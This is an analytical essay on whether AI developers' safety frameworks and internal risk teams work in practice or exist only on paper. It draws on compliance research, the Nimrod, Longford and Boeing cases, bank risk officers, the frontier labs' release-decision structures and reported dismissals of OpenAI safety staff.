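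The company therefore knew the consequences of announcing that a model had crossed either line. Karnofsky felt this distorted its assessment of risk. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished the company were not in that position.

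Karnofsky's statement is good evidence about incentives but much weaker evidence about conduct. He was well placed to feel the pressure, and a senior employee's admission of it is unflattering to the company. But he was also defending a change he had led, and the distortion was one of his reasons for it, so he had reason to stress the pressure and little reason to report a bad decision.

Outsiders would find it hard to check his judgement that no call was unreasonable. Anthropic says its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. When a result can be read either way, an outsider can hardly tell an honest favourable reading from a convenient one, and the q in the model is small. Anthropic says that in such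 cases it took the cautious course and applied the safeguards, as it did in May 2025. It also says it could do so at reasonable cost, so the decision does not show what it would have done if caution had meant pausing for several years.

Karnofsky also warned that people who find a rule broadly unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and lose sight of its spirit. He presented this as a general danger of burdensome rules with modest benefits, and did not say that Anthropic's staff had behaved this way.

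His account of the company's security work comes closer to Power's point. In practice, the policy's security standard focused people on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. He thought these limits were a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thought the company would probably meet even without the new limits. An auditor would have had to choose between these readings before deciding whether the company complied.

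Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the safeguards for the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it rewrote the policy instead. A company in the bottom row of the table can thus also withdraw its promise in public, an option the model leaves out.

### What pushes towards a real system

Fear of disaster should influence an AI developer more than most of the firms that Krawiec and Laufer had in mind. A company that fixes prices profits from the offence itself, whereas a developer earns nothing when a terrorist misuses its model, and its executives would suffer the consequences of a catastrophe along with everyone else. But a paper system saves the developer money and time, and nobody knows d, the amount by which a given safeguard cuts the chance of a rare disaster. People who want an early release can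 sincerely believe that d is tiny, and the bias that Krawiec describes in legal advisers is strongest when the information is ambiguous.

Damage to reputation adds to F. If exposure as a fraud would cost the firm $200 million in lost business on top of the $1 million fine, an even chance of exposure means an expected penalty of about $100 million, twice what the firm saves with a paper system. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected penalty falls to about $20 million, and the real system pays off only if d exceeds roughly three points. Concern for reputation therefore protects the public mainly where somebody can tell that a system exists only on paper.

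Employees can often tell whether a compliance system changes what the firm does. Testers know how many attempts they made per problem, whatever the written procedure says, and SB 53 protects risk staff who report a serious danger. Employees who believe in the work can also make a system work in practice by insisting on it. Karnofsky gives the example of filters that stop people from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with biological and chemical weapons. Engineers had to build the filters into the products and keep their running costs low. Others dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions and made sure partner companies ran the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like its policy, although he was unsure whether the result justified all the effort. Anthropic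 also credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters.

Paperwork helped in this case. Anthropic had published a report on the safeguards, and when somebody proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky thought that a public goal with the leaders' support worked mainly by leading colleagues to resist anyone who put it at risk. But if a company had little interest in reducing risk and had made its commitments to look good, he expected them to have little or no effect, and he thought the company would probably abandon them once they became burdensome.

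## How often do compliance systems in other industries turn out to be paper?

Nobody knows what share of companies' compliance systems exist only on paper, because nobody collects the figures. As Coglianese notes in *Building Better Compliance*, the US government surveys the public every year to estimate ordinary crime, but no agency does the same for corporate violations. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as whether companies did what they had announced or whether certified plants polluted less than others. Several found that firms had carried out less than half of what their documents implied. But a study of American factories found that a legal duty to plan for toxic chemicals reduced releases of them.

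### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Share buybacks are a convenient place to look for policy–practice decoupling because both the promised and the actual purchases can be measured. Buybacks return cash to shareholders and usually raise the share price. The board authorises managers to buy a stated number of the company's own shares, but the managers are not obliged to buy any.

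In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies at a time when investors were demanding more control over managers. The companies adopted 544 share buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each of the five years after a company adopted a programme, they calculated the fraction of the shares available under the programme that year that the company bought.

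On average, companies bought 9% of the remaining shares each year. At that rate, a company would have bought about 38% of the total after five years. The companies had bought a similar proportion in earlier programmes, 43% on average. Westphal and Zajac had also studied the long-term incentive plans that companies adopted, supposedly to tie chief executives' pay to performance. In 54% of those plans, the company never granted any shares.

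Companies bought fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance by also chairing it or having taken office before most of the directors joined. They also bought fewer when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left programmes unused. Westphal and Zajac infer that executives learn from one another that announcing a programme can be enough. Both effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's power lowered the yearly figure from 9% to about 8.6%.

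Investors did little to close the gap between announced and actual buybacks. Other work by Westphal and Zajac found that the market welcomed buyback programmes even when companies did not carry them out. Companies with more of their shares held by pension funds and other large institutions were, if anything, less likely to buy back shares. Professional outsiders with money at stake seem to have rewarded the announcement itself.

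Some companies have innocent reasons for not buying the shares they said they would. They may need the cash for a price war or a new product, and Westphal and Zajac could not observe what anyone intended when the board voted. They reasonably argue that such surprises should affect companies with strong and weak chief executives alike, but the surprises would still inflate the overall gap between announced and actual buybacks. Illinois News Bureau describes a study of more than 7,600 buyback programmes announced between 1980 and 2000, in which companies in financial distress were less likely to follow through. Some of those companies may never have intended to buy the shares, and others may have run out of money.

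### Systems with parts missing

Christine Parker had hoped that meta-regulation would make companies take responsibility for their own compliance. To check how far they had done so, Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, surveyed 999 of the 2,500 largest Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, had been urging firms to build compliance systems since 1991 and almost always demanded one as a condition of settling a case. It could not rely on the courts alone. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries and litigated 20 cases.

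Respondents answered 21 yes-or-no questions about their systems. Only 6.3% of the businesses had more than three quarters of the elements covered, while 46.2% had a quarter or less. Parker and Nielsen called the overall picture "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Lawyers they had interviewed earlier similarly said that clients would pay for a training session but were reluctant to pay for an audit.

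Firms most often had the parts of a compliance system that customers use, and least often had the parts that could damage an employee's career. Of the businesses, 91% had a clear system for handling customers' complaints, and 45% had a written policy on complying with the law. Only 17% had outside professionals check systematically for breaches, 13% counted compliance when judging individual employees' performance, and 12% had disciplined anybody for a breach in the past five years. The last figure is ambiguous, since a firm without breaches has nobody to discipline.

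These answers came from the businesses themselves, and an element can exist without working. A missing element doesn't prove bad faith, because a thin system, such as a complaints line alone, is cosmetic only if the firm presents it as a full one. The survey therefore counts incomplete systems, an unknown share of which are paper.

ISO 14001 is an international standard under which a plant identifies its effects on the environment, sets goals, assigns responsibilities and reviews the results. An outside auditor checks that these parts exist before a plant is certified. Researchers reported in *Business Ethics Quarterly* in 2011 that certified and uncertified plants did not differ significantly in environmental performance. Certified plants that had put the standard into practice thoroughly did better than uncertified plants, but the other certified plants did not. A customer who saw only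 the certificate could not tell which kind of plant it was dealing with. The thorough plants may also have been cleaner to begin with, in which case the standard had less effect than the comparison suggests.

McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, tested the assumption behind the American sentencing discount, that compliance programmes reduce lawbreaking. They compared large companies' ethics programmes with their records of workplace-safety violations and found that the programmes did not reduce violations. Companies with falling profits had more violations. The study's findings are weak evidence that the programmes were cosmetic, since a code of ethics is an indirect way to improve workplace safety. Companies that do dangerous work may also attract more inspections and invest more in programmes, which would hide a real benefit.

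### Rules that did change something

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. The laws left the goals and methods to each plant, much as SB 53 leaves them to each developer. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to these laws and some not. Plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by more than the others, and they were more likely to reduce how much of a chemical they used.

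Bennear's study is among the best evidence that meta-regulation can work. It covers ordinary plants instead of disaster sites and compares changes over time. But factories report their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that reported releases can rise or fall with the regulator's ability to verify them, so some of the measured change may be in reporting rather than actual releases.

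The planning laws also had an advantage that ethics programmes lack. Every plant in the data already had to publish how much of each listed chemical it released, so managers and neighbours could see whether a plan was working. AI developers have no such figure for the risk of a catastrophe.

Formal systems may also matter most where people are under pressure to break the rules. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* describes a study of 974 employees of profit-making organisations by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues. Ethics training, advice hotlines and similar measures predicted less deception only where employees felt strong informal pressure to act unethically. If the same holds at AI developers, a safety framework will help most at a company racing to release, and the pressure Karnofsky described is a reason to have one.

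Summarizing the research, Coglianese concludes that compliance management systems, as firms have run them so far, have at most a small positive effect on compliance. The literature review behind this conclusion found fewer violations and better risk management at firms with certain types of system. It also found that how well a system works depends heavily on managers' attitudes and the culture around it.

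Langevoort (2016) describes a growing demand from the US Department of Justice for large compliance systems, and settlements that impose them in the apparent belief that they make further offences less likely. Coglianese reports that Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin studied nearly 275 companies that had faced prosecution and found no correlation between repeat offending and requirements for audits or outside monitors. However, prosecutors may impose monitors on the worst offenders, which could hide a benefit.

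### One organisation, several views of the regulator

Figures for whole firms hide differences among their employees. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) used fieldwork at several sites to study how employees handled safety rules and talked about the regulator. Employees saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and whether they had a continuing relationship with it. Compliance therefore varied within organisations as well as between them.

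Each view gives people a different reason to comply. A safety officer who sees an ally might use a coming inspection to win money for a repair they already wanted. A manager who sees a threat has a reason to tidy the records before the visit. A technician who sees an obstacle may follow the rule while the inspector is watching, then return to the quicker method. Gray and Silbey hypothesized that the three views would lead to different levels of compliance, but they did not measure the rates.

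This finding implies that officials get a biased view of a company. In the invented AI company, they will mostly meet the person who writes the framework and answers questions from California, and that person may think of them as allies. The engineers who have to delay a release by a week to rerun test T may think of the officials as an obstacle, if they think of them at all.

### The Nimrod safety case

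On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a pipe carrying very hot air, in a compartment where the crew could not fight a fire.

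The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE had to list the ways the aircraft could fail disastrously, assess each one and explain how to control it.

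Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of the open hazards involved the hot pipe that probably ignited the fuel. For many of the others, BAE had recommended only vague further work. BAE's staff nevertheless gave the ministry the impression that they had finished the job, without disclosing how much remained. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly, and the ministry's project team accepted it.

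The Nimrod's documents were themselves unfinished, whereas a paper system is usually pictured as having complete documents that are not fully put into practice. A careful reader of the hazard log could have found the gaps in an afternoon, but two organisations whose job included reading it either failed to notice or did not object.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to an assumption, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. They expected the safety case only to document what they already knew, so they treated unassessed hazards as gaps in the paperwork. The exercise became box-ticking, although its purpose was to find dangers that nobody had noticed. Haddon-Cave made similar criticisms of military safety cases in general, saying that they were too long, that consultants wrote them without enough help from the people who flew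 and repaired the aircraft, and that auditors looked at process more than substance.

AI developers could easily make the same assumption. A company that has released ten models without a disaster may expect the eleventh to be safe and run the tests to confirm it.

### The audit before Longford

On 25 September 1998, the pumps that sent warm oil through a heat exchanger stopped at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia. The exchanger's steel became so cold that it turned brittle. When workers restarted the flow of warm oil, the exchanger broke and released a cloud of gas, which caught fire. The accident killed two workers, injured eight, and left much of Victoria without gas for about two weeks.

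Esso had an elaborate safety management system and thought highly of it. About six months before the explosion, a team from its parent company, Exxon, audited the system and reported favourably. The royal commission that investigated the disaster found the manuals repetitive, circular and hard to understand. It also had the impression that administering the system had become an end in itself, detached from the work in the plant.

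The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who gave expert evidence to the commission, examined the audit in *Lessons from Longford* (2000). Esso had planned a hazard and operability study of the plant for 1995 but never carried it out. In such a study, engineers and operators go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature went wrong. A loss of warm oil is the kind of event they would have considered. Hopkins argued that an audit must be good enough to find bad news and report it to senior managers, who should become suspicious if they hear only good news.

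Esso also focused on the wrong measure of safety. It was proud of having very few injuries serious enough to keep people off work, but such injuries come mostly from slips and falls and are a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. About a month before the disaster, the plant had an episode of abnormal cold that nobody entered in the incident reporting system. California's injury test for reporting a stolen model or a loss of control can similarly leave episodes that might serve as warnings unreported.

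After the explosion, Victoria began to require safety cases from its most hazardous plants. In the same period, safety cases were already failing in military aviation, where BAE was preparing one for the Nimrod.

### What an outsider could have seen

Both accidents had warning signs. The table lists the main ones and the access that an outsider would have needed to see them.

| Sign before the accident | Nimrod | Longford | Access needed |
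|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished analysis | 40% of hazards left open | Hazard study three years overdue | The full hazard log, or the schedule of planned studies |
| Smaller failures of the same kind | Fuel leaks across the fleet; a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in 2004 | Abnormal cold about a month earlier | Maintenance and operating records |
| Staff used to warnings | Leaks accepted as a normal part of flying the aircraft | Operators worked through hundreds of alarms a day | Time spent with crews or in the control room |
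| Checkers close to the people they checked | The adviser worked for the ministry's project team | The parent company sent the auditors | Very little |

Outsiders could see only the last of the four signs, and it is the weakest, because many companies with friendly auditors never have an explosion. The best sign in both cases was unfinished work, which a summary would have concealed, so seeing it required the underlying documents. Access would not have been enough without somebody willing to read them, since the Nimrod's independent adviser and the ministry had every right to see the log.

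Illinois's auditors, who start work in 2028, could use the same signs. They could count the risks that a developer has identified but not assessed, and record how long each has waited. The law requires them only to check compliance, but a growing backlog would be hard to leave out of an honest report.

### When paper becomes real

Some paper systems turn into working ones. Buybacks are again an example. From January 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, required companies to disclose every quarter how many of their own shares they had bought, but did not require them to buy any. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 programmes announced in 2004 and found that companies became more likely to complete their programmes after the rule took effect. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, such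 as companies having more cash to spend in those years, but the rule plausibly contributed because it made broken promises easy to see.

SB 53 also relies on disclosure, but summarizing its own tests gives a developer much more discretion than reporting a number of shares would.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including plants that had formally committed to policing themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through on this commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

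Several frontier developers published safety policies before any law required them, which counts in their favour under one of Short and Toffel's two conditions for real follow-through. The other condition, close monitoring by regulators, is largely absent in California, where officials cannot inspect a developer's tests. The European AI Office comes closer to meeting it because it can run its own evaluations. Short and Toffel's results come from air pollution, where an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, so they may not fully carry over to AI.

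Parker and Nielsen's survey also supports the case for enforcement. Businesses that the Commission had investigated in the previous six years had more training, more management reporting and more protection for whistleblowers than those it had not. The lawyers they interviewed agreed that clients rarely improved their systems until they got into trouble. Yet investigated businesses did not have significantly more compliance staff, so some of the improvement may have been manuals and courses that nobody had much time to apply. Parker and Nielsen saw their results as a reason for the regulator to keep promoting compliance systems, since enforcement had at least made firms build more of them.

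Staff can also change a system from within. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted formal budgeting rules under outside pressure. Its leaders did not believe in the rules and went on dividing the money informally. But the agency needed people to produce the paperwork, so it hired staff who knew the method, and they thought it was a good one. As their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to follow the rules.

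Power treated a special unit for dealing with auditors as an early sign of decoupling, and Tilcsik's agency would at first have fitted that description. But the staff it hired to carry out procedures for show later put them into practice. A developer that recruits safety researchers mainly to impress regulators may likewise find that they expect it to follow its safety framework. One agency cannot show how often this happens, and it depends on the staff staying long enough to gain influence. At AI developers, that will depend partly on how independent the internal risk function is.

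### Why these findings do not add up to a rate

The percentages in this research measure different things, so averaging them would not give the share of paper systems. The 54% refers to incentive plans under which companies granted no shares, and the 46.2% to businesses that had a quarter or less of the good practices on a list.

A further problem is that accident inquiries cover only failures, so they can overstate how common paper systems are. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 plants have paper safety systems and the rest have working ones. Over ten years, a plant with a paper system has a 5% chance of a serious accident, and a plant with a working system has a 0.5% chance. The paper group would have 50 accidents and the working group 45. A researcher who read every inquiry would find a paper system in 50 of 95 cases, or 53%, although the true share is 10%.

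If the true share of paper systems were 40%, there would be 200 accidents in the paper group and 30 in the working group, and the researcher would find paper systems in 87% of cases. To estimate the true share from accident inquiries, the researcher would need to know how much more dangerous a paper system is, which requires data on plants that had no accidents.

Hindsight adds to the distortion. Investigators explaining two deaths with unlimited access to the files will find overdue studies and ignored alarms, but many plants without accidents have them too. If investigators mistook 60% of the working systems for paper ones, the 53% in the example would rise to 81%. Krawiec's theory gives reasons to expect paper systems, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are either.

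A better method would start with a random sample. About twenty years ago the US Environmental Protection Agency picked one important rule each on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, and inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities for compliance. Coglianese reports that the share breaking the rule ranged from about 35% for hazardous waste to slightly more than 60% for water. These are real rates because the agency did not choose facilities in response to accidents or complaints. But they measure violations, and a facility can break a rule by mistake while running a serious compliance system. To count paper systems, inspectors would have to visit a random sample and test whether each system changes decisions, which is slow and expensive. In the meantime many people assume that the systems work. Garrett and Mitchell, in *Testing Compliance*, call this "hope-based compliance"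 and find it among both firms and their watchdogs.

The lack of an accident is also very weak evidence that a system works. In the example with 1,000 paper systems, 950 get through the ten years without a serious accident, and so do 8,955 of the working ones. An outsider who knows only that a plant has a clean record should lower their estimate of the chance that its system is paper from 10% to about 9.6%. For disasters as rare as those that safety frameworks address, a clean record would lower the estimate by even less.

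## How do internal risk teams lose their independence?

The budget staff in the agency Tilcsik studied won the agency over to their method. Risk staff can instead be won over by their company, until they see each release much as the product team does. This process, called capture, usually results from ordinary features of working for a company, most of which a sensible manager could defend. It seldom involves a bribe or a threat.

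### Six routes to capture

The head of a risk team usually reports to someone who is also responsible for the release. A common remedy in banking is to give the risk officer a second reporting line to the board, bypassing the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that bank shares did better during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference.

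**Pay and promotion.** Risk staff who own company shares gain from a successful launch, and the colleagues they obstruct may later sit on their promotion panels. Pay also shows how much a firm values the job. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) describes a study of mortgage lenders that measured a risk manager's power by their share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Lenders with more powerful risk managers made loans that defaulted less often.

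In the invented company, the testers need the training team to tell them which version of the model will ship, what tools it will have and whether anyone has changed it since March. Without this information, they can't challenge decisions that make the model less safe. Moving them into the training team would solve this problem, but they would then report to that team's manager and could become less independent. Because both arrangements have a drawback, neither proves that a company is acting in good or bad faith.

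Whoever sets the release date also decides how much testing is possible. If a test takes seven days and the testers receive the final version five days before launch, they must run a shorter test or ask for a delay. Asking makes them responsible for the delay, even though the product team caused it.

A risk team can lose its independence when its advice isn't recorded. A manager may have good reasons to overrule the team, but if the minutes give only the final decision, the manager doesn't have to answer for overruling it, and nobody can later count how often this happened. Staff whose objections are overruled and left out of the minutes will start to object only in the worst cases. After a few years, the minutes may show agreement at every meeting.

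A risk team may lose its independence when its task shifts from finding danger to helping the firm comply with rules or take risks efficiently. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of senior risk officers at fifteen large international banks, describes a choice between being a "compliance champion" and a "business partner". Officers who lean too heavily on the rules lose credibility with the business, and those who concentrate on advising it may become worse at policing it. These officers' roles had been expanding dramatically when the interviews ended in June 2007, just before the credit crisis.

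### What chief risk officers did to banks

Banks offer the best evidence on whether internal risk functions work, because many appointed a chief risk officer within the same few years and researchers can measure the risks they then took. The results seem to conflict.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that appointing a chief risk officer led banks to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later did so much damage. They suggest that risk officers arrived with an agenda of maximising returns for a given level of risk, which the new derivatives suited. Appointing them may also have made other managers less careful, since somebody else was now in charge of risk. In a summary by Newswise (2017), Pernell says that risk officers "rebranded themselves" in the boom of the 1990s, when banks questioned the need for them, and began to treat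 the safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008, but this is weak evidence on its own because the whole market was growing very fast.

Ellul and Yerramilli reached a more favourable result with a different measure. They built an index for 72 bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets. It combined six facts for each year:

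- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives;
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans in the crisis, and their shares fell less on their worst days.

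The components of the index show that a risk officer's title can mean little. A chief risk officer or equivalent was present in 80.6% of the yearly observations but was among the five best-paid executives in only 20.5%. In 69.3%, no independent director on the risk committee had any background in finance. The share of banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so in the worst year of the crisis, having one did not distinguish careful banks from reckless ones.

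The two studies therefore differ partly because one measures whether a bank appointed a risk officer and the other measures how senior and well paid the officer was. They also measure different outcomes, and a bank can hold derivatives without losing money on them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations scored higher on their index. A bank with a strong risk function might well trade more derivatives and still lose less in a crash.

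Risk officers can also lose their independence when they have power. In Pernell's account, chief executives moved the new officers into the top ranks to show regulators that their banks took risk seriously, and the officers used their power to bring the banks closer to their permitted limits. An outsider would need to know whether a risk officer can stop a trade and whether anyone expects them to. The invented company could give its head of risk a seat on the executive committee but also a bonus for on-time releases, which would discourage them from delaying one.

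The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test of the same question. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that the law forced to comply with banks that already did, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that the officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the new committees and officers did not explain the fall.

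This result holds for banks near the two limits that had chosen not to have these roles until the law required them. They are the banks most likely to have treated the requirement as a nuisance. The banks Ellul and Yerramilli studied mostly chose how strong to make their risk functions, so cautious banks may have chosen both stronger functions and lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli's extra statistical tests suggest caution is not the whole explanation, though they admit its effect is very hard to separate from that of the risk function. Banks that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than others afterwards, which suggests a bank's attitude to risk is slow to change.

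SB 53 is closer to the Dodd-Frank requirement than to Ellul and Yerramilli's index. It requires developers to describe their internal governance, and a developer can do that accurately without giving its risk staff any power.

### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

The Boeing employees who lost their independence were approving designs on behalf of the regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer, called "authorized representatives". Until the FAA changed the system in the 2000s, it appointed these engineers individually and they dealt with it directly. Under the newer system, Boeing selected and managed them.

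Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published their final report on the aircraft in September 2020.

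In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, the employees who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. The survey did not measure how many gave in to the pressure, and there is no similar figure from another manufacturer. But Boeing had evidence of pressure on its own checkers about two years before the first crash.

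The House report found several of the routes described above at Boeing. Managers were racing to match a rival Airbus model, and a countdown clock hung in a conference room of the MAX programme. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Representatives who knew of the simulator result did not report it to the FAA. The report also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected, so the regulator had been captured as well.

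In December 2020 Congress made it illegal, with a civil penalty, for supervisors at aircraft manufacturers to interfere with engineers' work on behalf of the FAA. Risk staff at AI developers have no such protection from pressure over a test result, and they answer to no regulator. Their independence depends almost entirely on their employer's written policies and usual practices.

### Who can stop a release?

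All four developers in the table name someone who decides whether a model is safe enough. The OpenAI entries combine two documents, and the Google DeepMind and Meta entries follow the frameworks each company published in February 2025.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually told afterwards; must approve in one case |
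| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee reviews; board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | Testing and safety teams | An "appropriate" governance body, such as an internal safety council | None specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | None specified |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most formal power to an individual, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves relevant development and release decisions, interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports that the company has broken it. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to intimidate, and a chief science officer knows what the models can do, but Kaplan also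 had a large stake in the success of the research he was judging.

The officer and the chief executive make the "ultimate determination" together, and the policy does not specify who prevails if they disagree. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect most of the directors. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that the company adds little to the risk already coming from other developers. This is a useful check on a convenient argument, but the policy does not specify who judges how heavily the case depends on it.

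Other provisions address particular routes to capture. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and they must also be able to report the officer to a board member. The board and the trust receive the internal feedback on a risk report along with the report itself, so there can be a record of objections. At least 200 employees see the final, unredacted report. About once a year, a third party reviews Anthropic's compliance with the policy's procedures but "not substantive outcomes", so the review would probably miss a captured officer who followed every procedure.

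Under OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI has said that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. When the company created the committee in 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several heads of technical teams. That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, became chair, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The change made the committee more independent, but little is public about how it has used its power. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about the committee in September 2026.

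OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy California and the European Union, describes a narrower role for the risk staff. The Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the document, but the legal department decides which updates are needed and manages them. The board committee sees material changes "for oversight". It makes sense for lawyers to maintain a legal document, but the company could come to judge its risk team by this one, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and neglect the more demanding Preparedness Framework.

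None of these developers lets the people who run the tests block a release, so the testers' influence depends on whether somebody senior listens. This is normal in business, and a tester with an absolute veto could also be captured or wrong.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

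The three researchers each reported a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him and that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to their letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

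OpenAI said the three employees it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, each had violated policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI released an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor the models, and protect open discussion. The company did not publish the specific violations.

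Neither account is easy to check. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, sometimes to protect the employee, and a company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them. The three researchers have an interest in their version and may not know everything OpenAI found. METR, which knows at least what Korbak sent it, declined to comment to NPR. The best evidence would be the written rule, the messages said to have broken it, and whether anyone else shared similar material without being dismissed.

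Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen three colleagues dismissed and can't tell which messages broke the rules has good reason to send fewer. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

### What SB 53 would have protected

SB 53's ban on retaliation might not have helped the three researchers, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni may qualify, but Wang's position is less clear. A contractor, or an engineer on the training team who noticed a falsified test, would probably not be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

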